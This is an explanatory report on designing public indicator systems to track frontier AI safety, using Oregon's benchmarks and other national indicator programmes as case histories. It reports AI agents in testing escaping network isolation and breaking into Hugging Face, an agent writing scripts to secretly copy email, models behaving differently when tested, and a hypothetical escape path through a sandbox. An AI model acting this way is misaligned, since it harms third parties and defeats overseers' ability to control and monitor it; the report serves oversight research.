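# Public Indicator Systems for Frontier AI Safety: Tracking Outcomes When Harms Are Rare and Data Arrive Late

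## What an indicator system is, and why AI safety is hard to measure with one

A public indicator system is a set of numbers or ratings that a government or a community publishes repeatedly, by fixed methods, to show whether conditions people care about are getting better or worse. Such systems exist for health, schools, the environment and general well-being. Researchers have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2021. AI safety is hard to measure this way because the worst harms AI might cause are rare or have never happened, and the data on other harms are late and incomplete.

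Each number in the set is an indicator, which stands for a condition that nobody can observe in full, such as how well a state's children are learning. In *Measuring Results*, a background brief for the Oregon legislature, Farr (2006) distinguished three kinds of indicator, using third graders as the example. Dollars spent per student are an input. The percentage of third graders with an individual education plan is an output, a product of the money and the work. How well the children read and do mathematics is an outcome. A school district can raise the first two figures without any child reading better, which is why Oregon based its public indicators on outcomes. Farr accepted outputs as measures of a state agency's performance only where reliable outcome data were lacking, and noted that outcome data are usually harder to gather.

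The same distinction applies to AI. Money for safety research is an input, and written safety plans are an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that 12 companies published or updated such plans in 2025. The outcome is how much harm AI systems do, which a count of plans does not measure.

An indicator needs a baseline for comparison. The baseline is the indicator's value when the count begins, such as 60 percent of a state's third graders reading at the expected level. A target is the value the indicator should reach by a stated date, such as 75 percent in ten years. If the state changes the reading test halfway through, the later figures can't be compared with the baseline, and nobody can say how much third graders' reading has improved.

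Publishers can show indicators side by side in a dashboard, or weight them and add them into a single score, called a composite index. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes composite indexes itself, warns that users often misread them because they cannot see how the producers calculated the score. An index that gave equal weight to AI fraud and to AI systems escaping from tests would not change in a year when fraud fell by a tenth and escapes rose by a tenth. A dashboard would show both changes but would leave readers to decide which one matters more.

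Someone has to choose the indicators, revise them over time and report them. A standing board is a permanent body with named members and a mandate to do this. Oregon had the Oregon Progress Board, which reported every two years on outcomes such as infant mortality, child abuse and air quality.

### Frontier AI and three groups of harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code and answer scientific questions. Today's frontier models will no longer be at the frontier in a year or two, so an indicator for frontier AI follows a population that keeps changing in kind, unlike an indicator for third graders, who are much the same from one year to the next.

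Bengio and colleagues sort the risks by cause into malicious use, malfunction, and the wider effects of AI on society. For measurement, sorting them by what people could count is more useful.

Some harms are frequent. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 listed AI-related scams separately for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, as KTVU reported in *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses, based on the totals in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. These figures are outcome indicators, although a single year provides only a baseline and no trend. The FBI cautions that they may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau counted complaints that mentioned AI,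 and a victim who mistook a cloned voice for her son's has no reason to mention it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80 percent of the time.

Surveys avoid part of this problem. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio generated by AI systems, and many are sexual images of real people made without their consent. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2 percent said that someone had generated such images of them. The survey counted people whether or not they had filed a complaint, and the researchers knew how many people they had asked. Complaint figures lack a denominator that measures exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could occur. For road deaths, exposure might be miles driven. For AI, it could be users (at least 700 million people a week by early 2026,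 according to Bengio and colleagues), requests, or hours of unsupervised work, and each choice could give a different trend.

Bengio and colleagues judge that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of even these frequent harms are limited. Counting these harms also provides little information about frontier models in particular, because cloning a voice does not require the year's most capable model.

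Other harms, such as a major cyberattack, a biological attack or a system escaping human control, would be severe but have so far been rare or absent. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That finding came from tests before release and concerned what might happen, so there was no outcome to record.

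Even the definition of loss of control is unsettled. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defined it as any situation where people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio and colleagues defined it more strictly, as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An incident that engineers end after a few days might count under the Panel's definition but would not count under the stricter one. A board that wanted to publish "number of loss-of-control events" would have to choose a definition, and that choice could determine whether it reported any events at all. A count of zero would not show that the risk is low, because a short period without accidents is compatible with considerable risk.

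The remaining harms are slow or diffuse. Governments already count jobs, and Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment in the early evidence, though there were signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. But job counts alone don't show how much of a change AI caused, since interest rates, trade and fashion also affect employment. Public trust in information is even harder to measure because it can erode over years with no single event to record.

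So only the frequent harms have an outcome that anyone can count today and put down to AI, and that count is partial.

### One escape, from first sign to harm

When an outcome is too rare to count, an indicator system can instead track the steps that lead to it. Take an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its developer is testing its hacking skills inside a closed network. The agent starts looking for loopholes in the test's scoring. It tries to get past the barrier between the closed network and the internet and fails, but on a later run it succeeds. It finds a password, enters another company's servers, and then copies private data or stops a service that other people depend on.

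A lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, such as a count of the data thefts or stoppages at the end of that path. A leading indicator is one that people expect to change before the harm occurs. Examples are the share of test runs in which the agent probes the barrier and the agent's score on a capability evaluation, a controlled test of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. A precursor is an event that completes part of the path to a serious accident, such as the agent getting through the barrier. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when engineers notice the breach and shut the agent down before it touches anything outside.

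A similar case occurred in July 2026, when agents being tested at the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to a passage of the UN Panel's brief quoted in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, and someone who fears a lasting loss of control would see it as a precursor, so a standing board could reasonably record it as both.

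Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report and co-chairs the Panel, named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the user intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Each can be tracked with a leading indicator. Testers can record how often agents pursue goals that nobody gave them, and they can evaluate what the agents are capable of. The barriers meant to stop an agent from pursuing such a goal can also be inspected.

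Industrial safety specialists do not all use the terms this way. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classed near misses and precursors as lagging because each reveals a safeguard that has already failed. Its leading indicators were routine checks that safeguards still work, which in the escape example would be the share of scheduled inspections that the network barrier passed. The disagreement is about whether to define "leading" and "lagging" relative to the safeguard's failure or to the harm, since a breached barrier comes after the safeguard fails but before the harm.

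HSE had good reason to want such events recorded, because chance alone often decides whether a failure ends in something minor or in a catastrophe. But not every count of small failures is a useful indicator. In 2007 a review panel blamed the oil company BP for judging the safety of its processes by lagging indicators. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, agreed that BP had relied on figures such as injuries that kept people off work, but denied that the lag was the problem. Whewell (2012), in *Performance Indicators*, a paper for a hearing of the US Chemical Safety Board, went further, arguing that counts of minor accidents show one limited aspect of how a company manages safety but otherwise have no bearing on the control of major accidents. A worker's sprained ankle, for example, is not an early stage of an explosion. By the same reasoning, we would learn little about whether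 agents can break out of a test from a fall in the number of invented facts in chatbot answers. A breached network barrier would be more relevant because it is a step in such an escape.

### How long the data take

After an event occurs, someone has to detect it, someone has to report it to whoever keeps the count, and the keeper has to publish the update before the indicator changes. The reporting lag is the sum of these three delays, each of which has its own causes.

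In the Hugging Face case, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents compromised the platform's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. It disclosed the incident that month and published a technical report in August, and the UN Panel's assessment followed on 21 September. This was quick for a serious event that had the world's attention. The same article describes a near miss that took longer to become public. An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, and the company disclosed this on 18 November, some weeks after it happened. Outsiders could not have learned of it any other way, because no email was copied.

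Routine statistics are slower. The FBI published its 2025 figures in early April 2026, about 15 months after a scam in January 2025 and a little over three months after one in December.

Detection is the step most likely to fail altogether, and when it does, it leaves a gap in the data that waiting will not fill. Some fraud victims, for example, stay silent out of embarrassment. Frontier models present a further obstacle because they may behave differently when observed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expects agents to become better at hiding their activity.

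Delay matters because governments have to make policy before the data are complete. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 contained a similar warning that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

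### The proposal to measure AI

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) is an early full statement of the idea that governments should respond to this difficulty with regular measurement. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but learned about AI mostly by convening experts when a problem arose, which was too slow. They wanted permanent public capacity to measure and monitor AI. They used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and "monitoring" to mean repeating the measurement over time to show changes.

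Whittlestone and Clark proposed monitoring two things. The first was AI systems already in use and their effects on society. Their model was a 2019 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that accuracy differed between demographic groups. They proposed running such occasional audits continuously. The second was new capabilities approaching the market, which governments could track through research papers, scores on standard tests and the amount of computing power that developers use. Rising computing power would serve as an early warning, which makes it a leading indicator, though they didn't use that term. One of their suggested pilot projects was a national record of concrete cases of harm from AI systems.

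The proposal differs from an indicator system like Oregon's in two ways. First, it was aimed mainly at policymakers, and it had no target and no public consultation on what to count. Whittlestone and Clark wanted the first projects to answer needs that policymakers had identified, because they foresaw that a measurement body might otherwise produce figures that no decision required. Second, they expected governments to test what any customer could buy and did not ask for privileged access to companies. This second difference has become more important since 2021. The Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation inside a company, where a government that tested only products on the market would have had nothing to examine.

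Could a public indicator system with a standing board and a focus on outcomes show whether frontier AI is becoming safer? Case histories from Oregon and from local communities offer evidence on who chooses indicators and how they revise them. The selection rules of national and international systems help show what makes a measure fit to publish, and comparative studies have examined whether publication changes decisions. Statistical theory addresses how much a low count of disasters can prove, and the nuclear power, chemical, aviation and banking industries have long recorded the events that come before disasters. For AI itself, there are incident records, controlled tests, and the judgement of experts and forecasters. We have to rely on that judgement where there are no outcomes yet to count.

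## Case histories: how Oregon and local communities chose and revised their indicators

Oregon ran a public indicator system from 1989 to 2009, long enough to revise its list many times and to reach the dates set for its first targets. The fullest account is *Achieving Better Health Outcomes*, a 2002 study by Howard Leichter, a professor of political science, and Jeffrey Tryens. Tryens had been executive director of the Oregon Progress Board, the standing board in charge of the indicators, since 1995, so the study is partly a self-assessment. It is more convincing on the system's failures than on its benefits. Tryens had little reason to exaggerate the failures, except perhaps those from before he arrived, while the evidence for the benefits comes mostly from interviews with officials and community leaders.

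### The plan and the first list

Oregon's economy depended on timber, and the recession of the early 1980s hit it hard. Over three years, incomes and wages fell by nearly 10 percentage points relative to the national average, according to *Aligning Government Priorities with Societal Hopes and Expectations* (Tryens, 1997), a paper for an OECD meeting. Neil Goldschmidt won the governorship in 1986 on a promise to revive the economy. He recruited well over a hundred leaders from business, labour, education and government to help write a 20-year economic plan, *Oregon Shines*, which was published in May 1989. The plan argued that good jobs would come only to a state with skilled and healthy people, so it also covered matters such as prenatal care.

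That July the legislature created the Oregon Progress Board to look after the plan. Its members were the governor, who chaired it, and nine citizens. Two legislators joined in 2001, bringing the board to 12. Its main work was to choose indicators, set targets and report to the legislature every two years. It had a staff of three or four, and it did not fund programmes or have the power to regulate.

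In January 1990 the Oregon Progress Board set up six steering committees to propose indicators, which Oregon called "benchmarks". The board turned their mid-April proposals into a public draft. Between May and October it held 12 meetings around the state on the draft, and more than 200 organisations and individuals sent written comments. The board then spent three months settling the list. According to its *Oregon Benchmarks* (1991), which went to the legislature that January, the final version differed substantially from the draft and combined hundreds of public suggestions with the board's own judgement. The legislature had kept the right to propose changes, and it made some before approving 158 indicators without a public vote.

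Besides preferring outcomes, the board wanted figures that could be collected regularly, stayed reliable over time and could be compared with those of other states and countries. It did not apply these rules strictly. It included spending on public infrastructure, an input, because it thought this was a reliable sign of how the state was doing, and a few indicators, such as the attractiveness of scenic highways, relied on expert opinion.

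Some indicators had no data. For example, the board wanted to track the share of children who entered kindergarten with the development expected at their age, but it had no figure for any past year and set no target. It published such empty rows to suggest which data the state should start collecting, and warned that it might drop an indicator if the data proved too costly. It also paid for a statewide survey of adult literacy to fill one of the gaps. A board for AI safety would have many more empty rows than Oregon did, and publishing them would at least show which harms nobody measures.

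The board singled out 17 indicators as urgent and called them leading indicators of the rest. If the state did not reduce teenage pregnancy within five years, for example, it would have more children at risk later. Most indicators had targets for 1995, 2000 and 2010, and many of these were very ambitious. In 1990 Oregon had 19.5 pregnancies per 1,000 girls aged 10 to 17, and the board wanted to halve that rate by 1995. Tryens later called this way of setting targets the "by God" method, as in "by God, we'll immunise every two-year-old". Barbara Roberts, who succeeded Goldschmidt as governor in 1991, saw the targets as a way to inspire Oregonians and never expected anyone to judge state agencies by them.

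### How the list grew to 272 indicators and shrank to 92

The list had little practical effect until the state ran short of money. Voters had limited property taxes in 1990, which left the state paying a larger share of school costs and forced it to cut funding for its other programmes by 15 percent. When Roberts prepared the 1993–95 budget, she told every agency to cut its request but let agencies recover part of the money by linking their work to particular indicators.

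Agencies searched the list for indicators that applied to them, and groups with no indicator asked for one. A business leader quoted by Leichter and Tryens recalled the reasoning: "If you didn't have a benchmark, you weren't worth measuring". Advocates for minority groups and the elderly also pressed the board to highlight their concerns. By 1993 the list had grown from 158 indicators to 272, and the 1995 report was so long that readers needed an index to find anything. In one far-fetched example, which Leichter and Tryens treat as folklore, the state arts commission claimed that it could reduce teenage pregnancy by keeping museums open from four to seven in the afternoon.

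The board itself estimated that the policy shifted about $130 million in that one budget towards programmes aimed at its most urgent indicators. In *The nitty-gritty of going beyond GDP*, Kroh cites a 2004 report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, for this figure.

Competition for money probably wasn't the only cause of the growth. Florida and Connecticut set up similar systems in the early 1990s, and their first reports had 270 and 300 indicators. A board that tries to cover everything people care about has no obvious reason to refuse another indicator. An AI safety board would face the same pressure, since child-safety groups, banks and biosecurity experts could each make a fair case for a measure of their own.

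The long list of indicators and the high targets led Oregon's legislature to let the board's statute expire in 1995, after Republicans won control in the 1994 elections. Some opponents complained that the board had tried to satisfy so many constituents that the list no longer served any purpose. Others disliked answering to voters for missing targets that nobody could have met. Some legislators also saw the system as a Democratic project, understandably, since every governor who had chaired the board was a Democrat. The legislature left the board's funding in place, and the new governor, John Kitzhaber, continued the board by executive order.

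Kitzhaber then appointed a task force of 46 people to review the whole system. More than 500 invited community leaders took part in the update. The review cut the list from 259 indicators to 92 and set a permanent ceiling of 100. In 1997 the legislature voted overwhelmingly to put the board back into law, this time with no expiry date.

The cut shortened the list but did not make it coherent. Leichter and Tryens ask why the list included early diagnosis of HIV but left out heart disease, when AIDS killed 2.2 Oregonians per 100,000 and heart disease killed 232. They attribute this to years of small changes that were each sensible enough when the board made them, but that the board made without a view of what the health indicators as a group should represent.

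The ceiling also didn't limit how much the board measured. *Tracking Oregon's Progress* (Weber, Worcel and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 2009 the board had 91 official indicators but used 158 separate measures to track them. The 1991 list also had 158 indicators, though some of those had several parts. In the Oregon Progress Board's committee papers from October 2008, for example, affordable housing is split into 74a for renters and 74b for owners. Separating the two groups is useful because they can fare very differently, but limiting the number of indicators does little for readers if each indicator can contain several measures.

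### Who took part in later revisions

After 1990 the board held community meetings across the state every six years (later eight) to update the plan. It also held public hearings on the indicators every two years, where anyone could suggest a change. About 50 people spoke in a typical round. Most were agency staff, experts or advocates, and the advocates often represented poorly served or high-risk groups.

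The board later added surveys, and in 2004 it sent one to an email list of about 1,500 people and publicised another through the media. It repeated both in 2006, and the results appear on the Oregon Progress Board's *Introducing Oregon Benchmarks* page. About one in nine people on the email list replied (205 of roughly 1,800). The public survey, which the board and its partners posted on their home pages, drew 48 responses from a state of more than three million people. Staff highlighted the comments they considered actionable, a committee turned these into recommendations, and the board decided on each indicator at a meeting in October. That July it had approved written criteria for indicators so that outsiders could see how it reached its decisions. It also issued a protocol for anyone proposing a new target.

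This is a much narrower public than the one that commented on the first draft. The narrowing is partly justified, because few people without training can judge whether a measure of prenatal care should count visits in the first three months or over the whole pregnancy. But agency staff were helping to choose the figures that legislators would later use to judge their agencies. If an AI safety board relied on open hearings, employees of AI companies would probably help choose the measures used to judge their companies, and they would know far more than the other participants.

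### The targets changed and the results were average

Oregon met only one of its original health targets for 2000. Infant mortality fell from 8.3 to 6.0 deaths per 1,000 live births. Teenage pregnancy also fell, but much less than the board had hoped, and more eighth graders were drinking alcohol than in 1990.

During the 1996 review, however, the board had replaced many of its targets with ones it considered ambitious but realistic. Oregon met the revised targets for 2000 on six of 11 health measures and came very close on two more. Critics called the change a blatant attempt to avoid bad news. Supporters replied that the board had learned from six years' experience and that the purpose of the targets had changed, because legislators now wanted to hold agencies to targets the board had first written as inspiration.

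The history of one target supports the second reading. The board had wanted 95 percent of babies to be born to mothers who received adequate early prenatal care. In the 1997–98 legislative session, a committee chair asked Tryens why the state was stuck at 81 percent. Tryens found that even the most successful states reached only about 90 percent. Those states sent nurses to visit pregnant women at home. Oregon did this only on a small, voluntary scale, partly because many Oregonians disliked the idea of a government employee coming to their home to advise them. The board lowered the target for 2000 to 90 percent, which the state also missed.

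Still, the critics had a point. The state Health Division recommended the lower target, and the indicator reflected its own work. A board that resets a target four years before it falls due can also see roughly where the trend is heading, so meeting the new target proves less. But the board changed the targets without changing the indicators or their baselines, so Leichter and Tryens, or anyone else, could score the state against both the old and new targets. They could not have done this if the board had redefined prenatal care instead.

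Comparing Oregon with the rest of the country avoids the problem of targets. Between 1990 and 2000 Oregon improved faster than the nation on five of ten health measures: infant mortality, immunisation, smoking among adults, smoking among pregnant women and drug use by eighth graders. It did worse on health insurance, early prenatal care, teenage births, eighth graders' drinking and child abuse. Leichter and Tryens conclude that Oregon was average. Their answer to whether the indicators made Oregonians healthier is "probably not, although we cannot be certain".

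The system's effect is uncertain because nobody knows what would have happened in Oregon without it. The national average is a poor comparison because other states differed from Oregon in many ways, and several ran their own indicator systems during the same decade. Tryens faced this difficulty in 1997, when he reviewed the ten indicators that the board considered most critical and found five successes and five failures. The successes included job growth and cleaner air, but he thought that only the rise in health insurance coverage came mainly from policies adopted since the plan. All five failures were in areas that had received a great deal of attention.

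Immunisation was one of Oregon's better results, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which years are compared. Leichter and Tryens report that the share of two-year-olds with adequate immunisation rose from 67 percent in 1990 to 80 percent in 2000. Elsewhere in the study they give 53 percent for 1994, and Tryens's earlier paper gives 47 percent for 1991. These figures can hardly all come from one series, unless the rate fell by 20 points in a single year. The end year matters too, because more than half of the 13-point gain came in the last year, when Oregon rose from 49th among the states to 20th.

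Until then, the effort had looked disappointing. Under a widely praised 1994 agreement, federal officials had waived rules and merged six vaccine funding streams into one in exchange for results. By the summer of 2000, a leader of the group responsible said that it still existed but didn't meet. State health officials credit the late jump to a computerised vaccination register, first proposed in 1994, which began reminding doctors and parents about missed shots in 2000. An evaluation that ended in 1999 would have found little benefit from five years of work.

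### Why county rankings had more effect than budget rules

A senior official in the legislature's budget office told Leichter and Tryens that in no budget except 1993's had legislators denied an agency money for lacking a link to the indicators, or given it more for having one. *Oregon State Legislators' Use of Oregon Benchmark Data in Legislative Decision-Making* (Misaras 2007), a master's project whose committee included the board's director, examined whether individual legislators consulted the figures.

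A 1993 law had required agencies to tie their internal performance measures to the indicators. Tryens judged the attempt largely unsuccessful. The state police, the transportation department and a few others took it seriously, but many agencies complied only in form and worked as they had before. When he asked the Health Division about prenatal care, he was surprised that nobody there had an answer ready. Officials told him a few days later that no single agency was responsible overall for the indicator.

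This difficulty came from measuring outcomes for a whole society. Child abuse depends on poverty, drugs, housing and much else, so no agency could change the figure alone or fairly be blamed for it. Local officials called the indicators "lofty" and "ethereal". One county commission on children and families started counting parents who had completed courses in skills such as anger management, a number it could influence and see change within a year. In the terms Farr used for schools, the commission had gone back from outcomes to outputs. That is reasonable if the courses do prevent abuse, and the commission had found that trained parents were less likely to abuse their children. People who track AI safety will face the same temptation, because they can count completed safety tests long before they have evidence on whether the tests prevent harm.

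In November 1997 the board published a data book that ranked all 36 counties on 27 indicators. Nearly every county official whom Leichter and Tryens interviewed mentioned it, often as the board's most important contribution, and it was popular with local newspapers. The administrator of one rural health department gave an example of what Leichter and Tryens call "outlier shame". When he told Rotary Club members that the county had 32 pregnancies per 1,000 girls, they took little notice, but they paid attention once he added that Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, had a lower rate.

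A ranking needs no target that people could dismiss as unrealistic, and readers can see at once whether their county ranks well or badly. Counties are also small enough for a few people to start something without waiting for the state budget. Marion County, which had the third-highest teenage pregnancy rate in the state, followed up with a report that broke the figures down by 33 zip codes, and distributed it to hundreds of organisations and individuals. This is evidence that rankings attract attention, but not that they reduce pregnancies. To compare AI developers in the same way, a board would need each one to report the same kinds of event and how widely its systems are used, since a company with more users will tend to have more incidents.

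Tillamook, on the coast, became the most celebrated county after it cut its teenage pregnancy rate from 23.8 per 1,000 girls in 1990 to 7.1 in 1994. Its churches, schools and health department had agreed to disagree about contraception and ran separate campaigns, which drew national media attention. By 1999 the rate was back up to 21.0. Leichter and Tryens attribute the rise to fading enthusiasm and the departure of people who had led the effort, including nearly 70 percent of the ministers. But they note that the rate fell to 7.8 in 2000 without any special programme. Chance may explain some of the fall and some of the rise, because in a county with 1,000 girls of that age, the best and worst years would differ by only about 17 pregnancies. Counts of serious AI incidents are even smaller, so changes in them may also partly reflect chance.

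The board's other success with the press was a 1996 report card that graded 50 priority indicators from A (target achieved) to F (conditions had got worse). To protect its impartiality, the board settled on the grading method before analysing the data. Newspapers across the state covered the report card. But readers took the grades as marks for the government, although the board had always said that businesses, charities and families shared responsibility for the results.

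The clearest benefit was better information. Before the indicators, according to a former state health official, policymakers were "literally guessing" how many Oregonians had no health insurance and where they lived, but ten years later they knew.

### Other states, local boards and Oregon's successor project

Leichter and Tryens also describe systems that other states built in the 1990s. Five of them differ widely in size and in how much say they gave the public.

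| State | Indicators | Who had a say in choosing them | Situation in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 300 | A 28-member council, after public forums and regional meetings | Ended in 1995 after one report |
| Florida | 270, of which 57 had targets | A commission and expert reviewers, with over 700 people advising on targets | Ended in 1998 |
| Maine | 58 | A 19-member council that consulted government, education, business and labour | Reporting every year |
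| Minnesota | 70 | A state planning agency, after hearings with over 10,000 people | Next report due in 2002 |
| Vermont | More than 60 | A state agency, without citizens | Reporting every year |

Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but public consultation didn't guarantee that an indicator system would survive. Vermont's agency left citizens out and was still publishing in 2001. Connecticut's council held forums around the state, but it disappeared when a new governor took no interest. Florida's system ended after the governor fell out with the head of the commission. The two systems that ended had also started with the longest lists of indicators, but Leichter and Tryens attribute their end to politics rather than length.

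Local governments in Oregon also set up boards. In 1993 the mayor of Portland and the chair of Multnomah County appointed citizens to identify indicators for goals that residents had already helped to write, and then gave the list to a permanent board of community leaders. According to a history by the Portland Multnomah Progress Board, its staff also did "benchmark audits", which examined what influenced particular indicators and what local groups were doing to improve them. One audit covered children's readiness for school, and another covered salmon in a local creek. Leichter and Tryens thought the state board badly needed this kind of analysis, but its staff of three could not do much of it. Tryens reports that Multnomah County also linked its spending to its indicators, at least in theory. He attributes the difference from the state to the form of government, since county commissioners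 faced fewer checks than state officials did, and county agency directors were less independent than their state counterparts.

Two counties in southern Oregon began their project in 1994. In 1997 they held meetings with 500 people to agree on what residents valued, before turning to measurement. A civic league published the resulting 40 indicators in March 2001, with the state average beside each figure. One organiser said that the project depended on the state board's example, and doubted that a region like theirs could raise the money if the state stopped planning ahead.

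Eight years later the state did stop. The board published its last report in February 2009, and Governor Ted Kulongoski welcomed it, saying "We have made progress, but we must do better", as The Skanner reported. On 30 June the board lost its entire budget. The Oregon Progress Board's *Yes, You Can Still Generate a Benchmark Report!* attributed the loss to the state's severe budget crunch. The Government Accountability Office, which Kroh quotes, pointed to the longer-term effect of term limits, which had left the legislature with fewer and fewer members who understood what the indicators were for. The board had kept its funding when it lost its statute in 1995, but the permanent law of 1997 did not protect that funding in 2009.

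Several legislators tried to keep the work going. The Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3504* (2009), as introduced, allowed a university, another state agency or a non-governmental body to support the board's operations. Kroh describes a later law that told the state's administrative department to use the indicators in budget decisions but did not specify how. Indicators may also be useful to people outside government. Ben Warner of the Jacksonville Community Council in Florida argued in the same article that they can spur the community to act when officials refuse to address a problem.

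In 2013 the Oregon Community Foundation, a charity, and Oregon State University took over part of the defunct Progress Board's work. Their project, Tracking Oregon's Progress, put 88 indicators online for the state and all 36 counties, with data back to 1990 where available. Weber and colleagues kept some of the board's series and added others, partly to match the governor's new ten-year plan. An advisory committee suggested several of the additions, and two former directors of the board commented on the report.

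*Tracking Oregon's Progress* (Callan, Seel and colleagues, 2024) shifted the project's focus from outcomes for individual people, such as incomes and graduation rates, to the conditions around them, such as affordable housing, clean air and local news. The aim was to get away from the idea that success is up to the individual. Foundation staff chose the topics with the help of published research and outside experts, and they acknowledge that they were more likely to pick up sources related to the foundation's own work. The old board would have had to take such a change through public hearings, but a foundation can decide on it alone. So nobody can count on today's indicators still being there in ten years, when a trend might finally be visible. After 2009, Oregonians could not count on their legislature to keep indicators either.

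## Published selection rules in national and international indicator systems

Four larger indicator systems have firmer support than Oregon's had: a national statistics office in the UK, an act of the Welsh parliament, an agreement among United Nations members, and a US federal health programme now in its fifth ten-year round. All four publish at least some of their rules for choosing measures. The rules most useful for AI safety cover missing data and small counts, since rare harms tend to involve both.

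### Who decides and who gets a say

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) chooses its own measures of national well-being, but it first asked the public what matters to them. Its national debate, held between November 2010 and April 2011, drew about 34,000 responses. People named things they valued, such as health and family, and statisticians then looked for data on them. This division of work suits a technical subject better than Oregon's later hearings, where few ordinary residents spoke. An AI safety board could likewise ask the public which harms matter most and let specialists choose the data.

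The UK measures also have to satisfy an outside regulator. According to ONS's *UK Measures of National Well-being Dashboard* (2026), the regulator checks that the statistics meet users' needs, that the data and methods are sound, and that ONS manages them impartially.

As in Oregon, the list grew, from 44 measures to 60 after a review in 2022 and 2023 (ONS, *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being*, 2026). The office couldn't keep them all current. One quarterly update had new figures for only 26 of the 59 measures then on the list (ONS, *UK Measures of National Well-being February 2025 release*, 2025). In February 2026 the office therefore announced that it would update the full set once a year and publish seven headline measures every quarter. It published the first annual update that June.

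In Wales, government ministers choose the indicators. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires them to publish national indicators and set milestones, which are targets. By law, an indicator only has to be measurable, in numbers or otherwise, against a particular outcome. The test for a milestone is stricter, because ministers must specify in advance the date for reaching it and how anyone will know whether Wales has done so.

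Welsh ministers published 46 indicators in March 2016, but the first eight milestones did not follow until December 2021, according to WCPP, a Welsh policy research centre. In the meantime, the government consulted on which indicators should have milestones and on changes to the 46 (Welsh Government, 2019). Jane Hutt, the minister responsible, promised in a statement to make changes only where there was a clear need, because the government had always intended the indicators for the long term. In 2021 the government held another consultation, *Shaping Wales’ Future*, which ran for eight weeks, and asked whether the pandemic called for revisions. There were 50 indicators by the end of that year (Welsh Government, 2023), so the list had grown much more slowly than Oregon's.

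Welsh ministers set the targets for their own performance. The independent Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, whose job is to protect the interests of future generations, can object publicly but cannot set the targets. In *Future Generations Commissioner welcomes milestones set by Government*, the commissioner approved of the first milestones and asked for more ambition in some areas.

The UN system has to satisfy far more governments. In 2015, UN members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals to reach by 2030, on matters from poverty to clean water. A group of national statisticians, the Inter-Agency and Expert Group, develops the indicators, and the UN Statistical Commission approves them. Other countries, charities, academics and companies can apply to join the expert group's working groups, according to the UN Statistics Division. The expert group reviewed the indicators comprehensively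 in 2020 and 2025, and makes smaller changes between reviews. The UN Statistics Division published the latest classification of the indicators on 30 March 2026, after the Commission approved the expert group's November decisions.

The US programme Healthy People 2030 sets national health objectives. Each objective is an indicator with a desired direction, such as "increase the proportion of people with health insurance", and usually a target for 2030. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs the programme through its Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP). A committee of experts from outside the federal government first recommended selection criteria. According to ODPHP, federal workgroups then picked objectives, the public commented on them, and HHS finalised the list. The order matters because the committee recommended its criteria before anyone knew which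 objectives they would exclude.

HHS has invited comments several times since the launch in August 2020. It proposed 12 new objectives in October 2024 and three more in the summer of 2026, with comments on those three due by 16 July, according to ODPHP's *Healthy People 2030 Seeks Public Comments on Proposed New Objectives*. It also asked whether to revise two objectives on children's screen time, after the Surgeon General warned about it. Work on the 2040 list was due to begin in 2026.

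### Measures without data

Healthy People's main list consists of core objectives, which have targets. HHS's *Announcement of Solicitation of Written Comments on Proposed Healthy People 2030 Objectives* (2024) gives five criteria for selecting these objectives. The data must be reliable and nationally representative, with a baseline from 2015 or later, and must include at least two more data points by the end of the decade. The issue must be of national importance, and effective ways of improving the outcome must already exist. The data must also help address differences between groups of people.

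An issue that fails some of these criteria can still become a developmental or research objective. Developmental objectives cover high-priority problems that have proven interventions but lack reliable baseline data. Research objectives cover serious problems that have no proven intervention yet, whether or not baseline data exist. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the programme launched with 355 core, 115 developmental and 40 research objectives. The developmental and research objectives, about 30 percent of the total, had no targets.

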